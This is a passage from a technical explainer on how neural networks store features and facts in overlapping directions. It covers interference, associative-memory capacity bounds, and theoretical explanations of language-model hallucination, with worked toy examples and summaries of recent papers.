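This layer makes 499,500 ANDs readable with 10,000 neurons, but the readouts have small errors that grow with the number of active features. If "Paris" and nine other features are active but "museum" is not, each of the nine adds about 0.1 to the readout for "Paris AND museum", which comes to about 0.9 when it should be 0.

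Sparser connections reduce the leak. If each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.01, the readout in that case falls to 0.09. But then only about one neuron in 10,000 reads any given pair, so keeping 100 neurons per pair would take a million neurons, which is more than one for every AND. In this example, keeping the leak constant as k grows requires a connection probability proportional to 1/k, so the width grows with k².

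Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed k and a fixed error tolerance, a width that grows as the eighth power of log d is enough. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features this comes to about 25 billion, before any constant factor, so the theorem describes how the width grows but doesn't give a practical estimate. If the input features are in superposition, the layer first has to recover them approximately, and the width rises to about √d, ignoring logarithms.

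Both widths grow more slowly than Adler and Shavit's minimum for the same number of outputs. The results are compatible because computing all the pairs is one fixed task with no list to specify, so the counting argument doesn't apply.

Adler and Shavit's design reverses the assignment for most features. Each output gets a random set of neurons, and the network routes that output's two features to those neurons. Features used by very many outputs would cause too much interference this way, so each gets a single code that its outputs share, as in Hänni and colleagues' design. With at most two active features, the network needs a width of about √d′ log d′, close to the minimum. With k active features, the width grows by a factor of about k2ᵏ log d. For k = 20, that factor is more than 20 million even without the logarithm. A better design may exist, but so far the near-optimal result covers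 only inputs with very few active features.

### How errors build up over layers

A language model has dozens of layers, and each works with the slightly wrong values that the previous one produced. Suppose every readout is too high by 0.01. A neuron that computes an AND adds two of them, so with one feature present it receives 1.01 + 0.01 − 1 and outputs 0.02 instead of 0. If the next layer combines values with that error, its error is 0.04. The error keeps doubling and reaches 0.64 after six layers, so the value for an absent feature is closer to 1 (present) than to 0 (absent). This is the worst case, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but Hänni and colleagues warn that the error can grow exponentially in a simple stack of such layers.

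Their remedy is to insert a correction layer after each computing layer. For one yes-or-no feature with readout x, correction is easy. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5)$$

gives 0 for anything below 0.25 and 1 for anything above 0.75, so it removes errors smaller than 0.25 completely. But it takes two neurons per feature, and there are more features than neurons. The correction layer therefore has to round many features at once in a shared code. Hänni and colleagues show that this is possible when the incoming interference is already small and the number of features is at most about m^1.5.

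Correction doubles the depth and also requires more width. A network that imitates n logic gates at each step, with k features active, needs a width of about n^(2/3) k², ignoring logarithms, and may still fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. For a million gates and two active features, that is a width of 40,000. With more than ten active features, the width exceeds a million, so this design no longer saves any. Adler and Shavit avoid the build-up of noise differently, by keeping the noise in each step small enough for a threshold to restore exact zeros and ones before the next step.

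Like the thresholds discussed earlier, both methods work for yes-or-no features but not for continuous ones. It is uncertain whether language models correct errors this way. In follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, small changes to an activation vector barely altered the output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence of such correction.

Under the crowding account, correction would erase most interference before it could influence an answer, but it would amplify the rest. If interference pushed an absent feature's readout to 0.8, the rounding function above would turn it into 1, and later layers would have no sign of the error. The result would look like a confident falsehood. No experiment described here has shown this happening in a language model.

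### Whether trained networks compute this way

These designs show what weights can do, but not what training finds. Reading an AND out of a trained network doesn't show that training produced it, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. A researcher could therefore detect an AND that the network never uses.

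The most disputed experiment is in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), where Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A bypass around the neurons, called a residual connection, carried x, so the neurons only had to supply the ReLU. Computing the ReLU for only 50 of the inputs, with one neuron each, would give an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, as if its neurons were computing more than 50 functions. Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, and gave it a separate name, compressed computation.

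Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the way the network encoded its inputs. It wrote them along 100 fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivered each input mixed with a little of the others. The neurons could lower the error by cancelling some of that mixture. In effect their target was

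$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix M holds the corrections for the overlaps.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. A network trained with the mixing term immediately returned to that error when they continued its training without the term. With random mixing, the advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M had its largest eigenvalues. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The mechanism is also not fully known, because a solution that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M beat the 0.0833 baseline but not the trained network. Still, the result with M at zero is hard to reconcile with the original interpretation.

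In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). (Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, from the squared error to the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. An error of 0.5 on one feature and none on another gives about the same total squared error (0.25) as an error of 0.35 on both, but about twice the total fourth power (0.063 rather than 0.030). The new loss therefore favours computing every feature fairly well over computing half of them perfectly.

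Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the rest. The spread of the error across features (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 0.999. It would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the other half had equal errors. For the five exponents tested between 2.5 and 8, the spread was 0.028 to 0.046.

In the fourth-power network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. To test whether these groups of neurons identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the second feature's output was the strongest. A network that handled only half the features had about 28 times the trained network's loss, and adding a constant guess for the other half lowered this only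 to 26 times.

Sharing did reduce accuracy. An active feature leaked into the outputs of inactive ones, and shrinking all the outputs kept that leakage small, so the outputs rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Interference caused a measurable error in this trained network, but the error was that correct outputs were too small, and the network had only one layer.

This is good evidence that training can find shared computation, but much weaker evidence that language models use it, because the result depended on the loss and language models are usually trained with neither of these losses.

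The task also matters. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 yes-or-no inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. Under a version of squared error, the networks learned a solution in which ANDs shared neurons, but it differed from Hänni and colleagues' sparse design. Every neuron read every input, with either a positive or a negative weight (typically about 0.1 or −0.25). For any pair of inputs, the readout added the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two inputs had the same sign and subtracted the outputs of those whose weights had opposite signs. Even with enough neurons for one per AND, the networks spread each AND over all of them.

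This solution began to break down at about ten active inputs, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, so they gave about 0.8 when both were present and still gave about 0.4 when only one was.

### Interference weights

Overlap also creates connections that serve no purpose. Suppose a matrix A holds the weights between two layers, feature j has direction w_j in the first layer, and the second layer reads feature i with the vector v_i. The strength of the connection from feature j to feature i is then

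$$U_{ij} = v_i \cdot A w_j$$

With d features in each layer, there are d² such connections, but A has only m² entries, so the network can't set every connection independently. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls the unwanted part of these connections interference weights.

The earlier example with three features in a plane has unwanted connections between them. If the next layer only copies the features and reads each along its own direction, every feature should connect to itself with strength 1 and to the others with strength 0. But "French" connects to "Paris" with strength 0.6, and "museum" connects to "Paris" with strength 0.8. These strengths are the cross-talk values from before.

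Olah and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starting points to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, where a network had to imitate a random pattern of connections with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a researcher can't remove the interference by discarding small weights. Olah and colleagues point to a similar overlap in the weights of a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier.

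One way to identify an interference weight is to delete the connection and check whether the network's loss gets worse. With ten million features in each layer, this would mean testing 10¹⁴ connections. Olah and colleagues consider approximations that need less computation, such as the size of a connection's average effect, but stress that all their findings are preliminary.

An interference weight in a language model could, in principle, connect a person's name to the wrong birth month. The crowding account of hallucination depends on errors like this, but Olah and colleagues didn't test whether interference weights cause factual errors. Training also tends to weaken the most damaging connections, since they raise the loss. In the copying task, when each feature was active on only one input in a thousand, the interference weights stayed below a fairly sharp upper limit.

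## How limited memory leads to wrong facts in theory

Interference can produce a wrong birth month only if it raises a wrong answer's score above the right answer's. A matrix that stores facts is the simplest model in which this can happen, and is small enough to work through by hand.

### A matrix that stores facts

Suppose every subject x has a vector e_x of length one, and every answer y has a vector u_y of length one. To store the fact that subject x has the answer f(x), multiply each entry of the answer's vector by each entry of the subject's vector and write the products in a table. This table is the outer product of the two vectors. The memory is the sum of these tables over all the facts:

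$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

To ask about a subject q, multiply the matrix by that subject's vector:

$$W e_q = u_{f(q)} + \sum_{x \neq q} (e_x \cdot e_q)\, u_{f(x)}$$

The result is the right answer plus the answers for all the other subjects, each weighted by how much its subject's vector overlaps with the one in the question. The memory then takes the dot product of this result with every answer vector and returns the answer with the highest dot product. If all the subject vectors are perpendicular, the sum on the right is zero and every answer is correct.

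Suppose the memory stores the birth months of three people in two dimensions. Ana has the vector (1, 0) and was born in May. Ben has (0.6, 0.8), Carla has (0.6, −0.8), and both were born in June. May and June have perpendicular vectors, so only the people's vectors overlap.

| Question | Score for May | Score for June | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | June (wrong) |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 | June (right) |
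| Carla | 0.6 | 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 | June (right) |

Ben and Carla each contribute only 0.6, so neither alone could change Ana's answer to June. Together they do, because they share a birth month. The wrong answer for Ana also scores higher than the right answers for Ben and Carla. If the memory gave no answer whenever its best score was below 1, it would still give the wrong answer for Ana but withhold the right ones for Ben and Carla.

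No other matrix would get all three facts right with these vectors. Ana's vector is the sum of Ben's and Carla's, divided by 1.2, so any matrix that ranks June above May for both of them also ranks it higher for Ana. The memory still has enough room for the facts, since three facts with two possible answers each amount to three bits and the matrix has four entries.

Moving Ben to (−0.6, 0.8) and Carla to (−0.6, −0.8) fixes the error. Ana then scores 1 for May and −1.2 for June, while Ben and Carla still score 0.72 for June. The facts, the number of dimensions and the size of the matrix haven't changed, so in this small case the overlap caused the wrong answer. The move changes the sign of the overlaps with Ana but not their size.

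A nonlinear memory can fix the error without changing how any subject is represented. Suppose the question is about Ana, and the memory weights each subject by the cube of its overlap with Ana. Ben and Carla together then add only 0.43 to June, while May scores 1, so the memory returns May.

### How many facts the matrix can hold

With many subjects, checking each overlap is impractical, so theorists usually assume the vectors are random. Under this assumption, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that an m × m matrix can, with high probability, recall N facts without error if each subject has a different answer and m² exceeds N by a factor that grows as a power of log N. The number of facts the matrix can store is therefore nearly proportional to its m² parameters. With perpendicular vectors, it could store only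 m facts.

A rough calculation shows where m² comes from. Each unrelated fact adds the product of two overlaps to an answer's score, one between subjects and one between answers. Each overlap is typically about 1/√m, so their product is about 1/m. These contributions have random signs, so N of them add up to about √N/m. For m = 1,000, this noise is about 0.1 with 10,000 facts and about 1 with a million facts, which is as large as the signal. The right answer has to score higher than every other answer, so the noise has to stay well below 1, which adds a logarithmic factor to the required m². When Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices, the m² they needed grew in proportion to N log N.

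Overlap makes this memory efficient. Without it, a matrix with a million entries could store only 1,000 facts. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, a small transformer trained on a finite sample can also reach the higher capacity that overlap allows.

The requirement that every subject has a different answer matters because facts such as birth months don't meet it. Suppose 12,000 people share 12 birth months evenly, again with m = 1,000. The stored facts about the 1,000 people born in June each leak about 0.03 into a question about someone else. These leaks all go to June and typically add up to about 1 in size, positive or negative, so they often outweigh the right month. Nichani and colleagues note that when subjects share answers, the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about m, although it still has m² parameters.

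A transformer also has nonlinear memories called MLPs. These are two-layer networks between the attention layers, which move information from one word to another. Nichani and colleagues constructed an MLP that weights each leak by a power of the overlap, as in the example with cubes. The cube of a 0.03 overlap is about 0.00003, so even a thousand leaks into one answer do little harm. The number of facts this MLP can store is also nearly proportional to its number of parameters.

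They also proved that no memory can do much better. Recalling N independent facts with K equally likely answers each takes at least N log₂ K bits, and a network with random overlapping vectors gets within logarithmic factors of this limit. Overlap causes no wrong answers below the network's capacity, but far above it some wrong answers are unavoidable however the network arranges its vectors. The effects of overlap and of limited memory are hard to separate because they appear at about the same number of facts, unless the arrangement is worse than it needs to be, as in the example with Ana.

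### False memories between true ones

The matrix above makes errors by confusing the answers it has stored. Energy-based associative memories, another family of models, can also produce items that no one stored. These models represent stored patterns as valleys in a landscape. A cue starts at some point and rolls downhill, and the memory returns the point where the cue stops.

Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, studied a landscape in which every stored pattern can be recalled exactly and extra valleys still form between them. Each stored pattern ξ contributes

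$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - \frac{\lVert x - \xi \rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right)$$

at a point x, where ρ is how far the pattern's influence reaches. The landscape is lowest where these contributions add up to the most.

Suppose two patterns sit on a line at 0 and 1, and each one's influence reaches a distance of ρ = 0.8. The total influence is 1 at each pattern, since neither reaches the other. Moving from 0 towards 1, the total falls to 0.94 at 0.2, where the second pattern's influence begins, and then rises to 1.22 at 0.5. A cue at 0.3 therefore settles at 0.5, even though it is closer to the pattern at 0. The total is higher at this false memory than at either true one, so its valley is deeper. If ρ is 0.5 or less, the two ranges don't overlap and the false memory disappears.

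These false memories depend on the choice of landscape. A more common choice, which uses exponentials instead of the ReLU, never has more valleys than stored patterns, and a new valley forms only when old ones merge. Hoover and colleagues call the extra valleys "emergent memories" and treat them as a useful source of novelty. Their experiments used images, so the work isn't evidence about language models, but it shows that a memory can store every pattern it was given and still contain false ones that are just as stable.

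### Storing facts in the subject's own vector

The matrix memory takes the subject vectors as fixed and stores facts in the weights. A language model also learns its embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words, so it could store facts there instead. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed this alternative using a task with N subjects and R relations, such as "mother" or "employer". Each relation randomly pairs the N subjects one-to-one with N attributes.

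Their theorem is that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly with embeddings of width

$$m = 6R \log N + 1$$

and a three-layer MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. The construction divides each subject's vector into R blocks, one for each relation, and writes a code for the matching attribute in each block. When a question names a relation, the MLP keeps that block and sets the others to zero. A ReLU can do this if the network first adds a large negative number to the entries it wants to remove. The codes for different attributes are nearly perpendicular, so a last comparison identifies the right one.

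The width is small, but the memory has moved from the MLP's weights to the embedding table. A million subjects with 16 relations each make 16 million facts, for which the formula, using natural logarithms, gives a width of about 1,330. The MLP needs only a few million weights, or some constant multiple of that, but the embedding table has a million rows of 1,330 numbers each, or about 1.3 billion numbers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only about 67 dimensions but doubles the number of rows. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total parameter count is similar to that of memories that store facts in their weights. The advantage is that a language model needs an embedding table anyway, and looking up a row takes very little computation.

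In this design, if the blocks in a subject's vector have to share dimensions, the readout mixes in other facts about the same subject, rather than other subjects' answers as in the matrix memory. A question about someone's mother might then get the name of their employer. Ravfogel and colleagues' construction also predicts a second kind of error, in which the network gives the attribute of a subject with a similar vector or an attribute with a similar code. In their small trained networks, most errors were of the first kind, with the right person but the wrong relation.

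Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", need more memory. If the network has to answer in one pass, the known constructions need either an MLP whose width is proportional to NR or embeddings whose width grows with R raised to the number of steps, which is 4,096 for 16 relations and three steps. If the network can write down each intermediate name, it can look up that name's row in the table and needs little more width than for a single step. So a network that has stored every fact needed to answer a question can still fail to answer it in one pass.

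### A limit that applies to any memory

Wang and colleagues derived a limit on recall that doesn't depend on vectors at all. There are N possible questions, each with one of K answers chosen at random. The learner sees the answers to n of them, keeps at most B bits of memory, and then has to answer a randomly chosen question. The argument has four steps:

1. If the learner never saw the question, its memory contains nothing about the answer. It can only guess, and it is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/K.
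2. The n answers it did see could form Kⁿ different lists. A memory of B bits has only 2ᴮ states, so many lists have to share a state.
3. Suppose the learner may get a fraction D of the seen answers wrong. One reconstructed list can then stand for every list that differs from it in at most that fraction of places. Counting these lists shows how many bits per fact the learner needs for an error rate of D:

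$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h(D) - D \log_2 (K-1)$$

Here h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) accounts for which answers are wrong. The last term accounts for the K − 1 wrong values each of those answers could take.

4. The learner has B/n bits per fact. Let δ*(B/n) be the smallest error rate that this many bits allow. A question is one the learner saw with probability n/N, so the overall error E satisfies

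$$E \geq \frac{n}{N}\,\delta^*\!\left(\frac{B}{n}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The left-hand term is lossy recall, and the right-hand term is missing coverage. The table shows both for 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each and a memory of 160 bits. Storing one answer perfectly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so the memory can hold 48 answers this way.

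| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error on seen facts | Minimum overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0 | 0.896 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.011 | 0.891 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.875 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Training the model on 500 facts instead of 50 makes its recall of each one far less reliable, but overall error still falls slightly. A badly stored fact is still better than a random guess, and the model now has stored facts for ten times as many questions. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that learning more facts had helped, and would miss that the model is now wrong on about two thirds of the facts it was trained on.

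The table assumes forced storage, in which all the facts share the memory. A learner could instead use selective storage, keeping some facts well and ignoring the rest. If it kept 48 facts perfectly and guessed on everything else, its overall error would stay at 0.891 however many more facts it saw. Wang and colleagues point out that extra data can't raise a learner's best possible overall error if it can ignore new facts. A neural network may not be able to ignore them, because it stores every fact by adjusting the same weights. If overall error rose as a network learned more facts, limited memory alone would not explain it. Wang and colleagues list interference among the possible additional causes.

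The proof only counts memory states, so the bound would apply equally to 160 light switches, or to a network that gave every fact a perpendicular direction but stored its weights with too few digits. Interference may cause the unavoidable errors in a network with overlapping directions, but the bound can't show that it does. Neither can the predicted pattern that Wang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned language models on made-up facts.

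The bound also assumes that no answer helps to predict another. If each stored fact determines the answers to ten questions, the minimum overall error with 250 stored facts is 0.716 instead of 0.882. Much real knowledge has this kind of structure, though birthdays mostly don't.

### Errors that need no crowding

A model with unlimited memory would still make some false statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Their argument uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the items in a sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next item isn't in the sample is also about 20%.

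Suppose each item states a person's birthday. A model that produces such statements with realistic frequencies has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it never saw. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for each new person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

The argument uses the facts a model saw only once to estimate how many facts are missing from its training sample. It is therefore about facts the model never saw, not about forgetting facts it saw once. It also applies only to a model whose output has the same statistics as its training text. A model that answers every question about an unfamiliar person with "I don't know" avoids these errors, because it no longer imitates that text.

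*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper on test incentives, combines this statistical pressure with the reward for guessing. It links hallucination to classification, since a model that can't distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one will sometimes produce the false one. The supplementary proof builds on the same estimate from items seen once.

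Training can also produce plausible errors temporarily, even when the training data covers every fact and the embeddings don't overlap. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified transformer with perpendicular embeddings on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. Partway through training, its loss levelled off at the value produced by giving each of the 8 answers equal probability. The model had learned which answers fit the relation but was not yet using the subject, like answering a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. With more training, the loss fell to zero.

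They call this a hallucination stage, and proved that it occurs when there are many more subjects than relations. The model might never get past this stage for facts that appear too rarely in training, though they didn't test this. The overcrowded matrix memory also gives plausible answers that belong to other subjects, so this kind of error alone doesn't show that interference was the cause.

### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

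The matrix memory gives the answer with the highest score, even for a person it has never stored. To abstain at the right times, a model also has to distinguish the facts it stored from plausible statements it didn't, which takes additional memory. Wang and colleagues leave this memory out of their bound by assuming that the learner knows which facts it saw without having to store that information. Recording which 50 of the 5,000 questions those facts answer would take about 400 bits, two and a half times the whole memory in the example.

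Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculated how much memory this takes. They consider a small set of true claims among a vast number of plausible false ones, with no pattern to tell them apart. The model sees every true claim in training, so nothing is missing. If it has to accept all the true claims and may accept only a fraction q of the false ones, it needs

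$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

bits per true claim. With ten bits per claim, it accepts about one false claim in a thousand.

Guo and Li proved that a model with too little memory minimises log loss, a standard measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, by giving every true claim the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but it gives the remaining fraction q exactly the same confidence as the true claims, instead of being less confident about doubtful ones. No confidence threshold can remove these false claims without also removing all the true ones. Small transformers that Guo and Li trained on random strings also gave some false strings high confidence, although their scores were more spread out than the theory predicts.

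For example, choosing one birthday out of 365 dates takes about 8.5 bits. If a model has 8.5 bits per fact for recognising birthdays, q is about 1/365. For a person the model has never heard of, on average one of the 365 dates will then look as certain as a real memory. If the errors are independent, about 63% of such people will have at least one such date. With 20 bits per fact, only about one in 2,900 will.

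Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend this result to models that recall only some of their facts. If a model has r bits per fact and accepts a fraction α of the true claims, then in the limit where true claims are rare, the fraction of false claims it accepts is at least

$$2^{-(r + h(\alpha))/\alpha}$$

where h is the same function as before. With ten bits per fact, this minimum is about one in a thousand at full recall and one in four million at half recall. A model can therefore make far fewer false statements if it gives up on some facts and uses the memory for the rest. But it has to store its facts differently to do this. Raising the threshold on Guo and Li's optimal memory would not help, since its false claims have the same confidence as its facts.

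Xu and colleagues also show that learning general rules leaves a model less memory for individual facts. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits to store 1,000 unrelated facts. If rules take up 3,000 of those bits, the lowest rate at which the model can accept falsehoods while still recognizing every fact rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. In their experiments on made-up networks of relations, adding rules made a model of a given size accept more falsehoods, even though the number of training facts stayed the same. Larger models were affected less. The theory doesn't determine how training divides memory between rules and facts, so it can't predict the rate for a real language model.

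Guo and Li can be right even if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining when it is uncertain. Guo and Li show that a model with limited memory cannot both recall a useful share of its facts and accept no falsehoods when the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit. This does not rule out a model that avoids false statements by always abstaining, since that model recalls no facts.

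Incentives can lead a model to guess even when it can identify exactly which facts it has stored. In Wang and colleagues' example where the learner has seen all 5,000 facts, the best learner that must answer every question gets about 845 right and 4,155 wrong. A learner that keeps 48 facts chosen in advance and abstains on the rest gets 48 right and none wrong. The first learner scores higher on a test that counts only correct answers. If the test also takes off a point for each wrong answer, the first learner scores about −3,310 and the second still scores 48. Both have the same amount of memory, so which one a developer would choose depends only on the scoring rule.

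Changing the reward changes how often real models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This suggests that the models already had some information about their own uncertainty but weren't using it.

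Overlap explains less about abstention than either incentives or limited memory. It can give a wrong answer a high score, as it did for Ana, but it doesn't explain why a model answers when every score is low. Limited memory can make a model as confident in a false claim as in a fact, so the model should tend to repeat the claim when asked again, whereas guesses encouraged by incentives should vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which looks more like guessing.

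## What small trained networks do when features outnumber dimensions

The theory so far describes arrangements that a network could use, but training might produce different ones. Nobody can check this directly in a language model, because nobody has a full list of its features. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial data, where they choose the features themselves.

### A network that compresses and reconstructs

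Most of this work builds on a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to squeeze d features into m dimensions and recover them:

1. Generate d feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, to get the activation vector h.
3. Take the dot product of h with each feature's direction, add a number b_i called the bias, and apply a ReLU:

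$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

4. Compute the loss, which is the sum of I_i (f_i − f̂_i)² over all features. The researcher sets the importance I_i, which determines how much an error on feature i counts.

Step 2 multiplies the feature values by a matrix whose columns are the directions. Step 3 multiplies h by the transpose of that matrix, so the network reads each feature along the direction it was written in. Training adjusts the directions and the biases. If a feature has no direction, its bias settles at the feature's average value, and the network outputs that average for every input. If a feature shares its dimension, a negative bias can cut off small amounts of positive cross-talk.

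Elhage and colleagues first gave the network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions and the other three got none. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the four most important formed two pairs, and the features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, all five pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

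Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, no matter how sparse the features were. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when the features were very sparse.

### Why the transitions are abrupt

The earlier case of two yes-or-no features in one dimension shows why features gain or lose a direction suddenly. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has importance I. The average loss is Ip if the network drops the second feature, p if it drops the first, and (1 + I)p² if it stores them in opposite directions.

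At p = 0.1, sharing has the lowest loss when I is between 1/9 and 9. That range widens to between 1/99 and 99 at p = 0.01, and disappears at p = 0.5. All three losses change smoothly with I, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where two of them cross. For example, when I rises past 1/9 at p = 0.1, the second feature goes from having no direction to having one of full length.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, using continuous feature values. They found the same three regions, with sharp boundaries between them. Their theoretical calculation compared only three arrangements, chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues point to a comment published with the original report, in which Tom McGrath calculates the loss exactly and finds another region. When both features are common and important, the network can give them the same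 direction, with a length of about 0.71. It then outputs the average of the two values for both features, so they can't be distinguished from its output.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Between a full dimension and none, a feature can have a fraction of one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define this fraction as the feature's capacity:

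$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity "dimensionality".

They calculated it for networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they made the features sparser, the capacities clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes:

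| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs persisted over a wide range of sparsity. Different shapes occupied perpendicular parts of the space, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. For example, a network with five features in three dimensions could put three in a triangle and the other two in an opposite pair perpendicular to it. This arrangement limits how many other features can leak into one feature's readout.

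Elhage and colleagues suspect that these neat shapes are partly a quirk of their toy model. Scherlis and colleagues used a different activation function and got one large group with much less structure.

In every row of the table, the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. No arrangement can do better, for a reason that takes three steps to see:

1. Turn on feature i alone, with the value 1, and list all d readouts before the bias and the ReLU. The ideal list has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between the actual list and the ideal one.
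2. The readouts all come from an activation vector with m entries, so the actual lists lie in a space of at most m dimensions. The squared cosine can't exceed the squared length of the ideal list's shadow (its perpendicular projection) on that space.
3. The d ideal lists are perpendicular and have length one. The squared lengths of their shadows therefore add up to exactly the dimension of the space, which is at most m.

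The total can also be less than m. In the example with Paris, French and museum, the capacities are 0.50, 0.74 and 0.61, which add up to 1.85 of the two available dimensions.

### Which features get a full dimension, a fraction or none

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed amount to be divided among features. If two features each have a fraction of a dimension, and a little more capacity would lower the loss more for the first than for the second, then moving some capacity from the second to the first would lower the total loss. At the best allocation, a little more capacity must therefore lower the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. For a feature with a full dimension, the last bit of capacity it receives lowers the loss by at least that much, and for a feature with none, the first bit would lower it by at most that much.

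Giving a feature a fraction of a dimension is worthwhile only if extra capacity has diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity helps more than the last, the best arrangement gives every feature either a full dimension or none.

To calculate the fractions exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its target is a weighted sum of the squared feature values, with the importances as weights. If two features share a neuron in opposite directions, the neuron computes

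$$(f_1 - f_2)^2 = f_1^2 + f_2^2 - 2 f_1 f_2$$

The last term isn't in the target. Scherlis and colleagues call such terms "hallucinated correlations", because the output depends on a combination of features that has no effect on the correct answer. The extra term is zero unless both features are present, so it matters less when features are sparse.

The measure of sparsity in this model is kurtosis, κ, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling its variance to 1. It equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a feature that is positive or negative with equal strength when present, it equals 1/p. If κ is above 3, the best capacities are

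$$C_i = \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa - 3} \cdot \frac{I_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{\kappa - 3}$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The cut-off λ is the importance at which a feature gets a full dimension, and its value follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m.

For example, suppose a network has two dimensions for four features with importances 2, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and each feature is present in one input in 21. The cut-off is 1. The first feature gets its own dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets none. If κ were 3 or lower, no features would share a dimension. The first feature and one of the middle two would each get a full dimension, and the network would ignore the other two.

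### What this means for rare features

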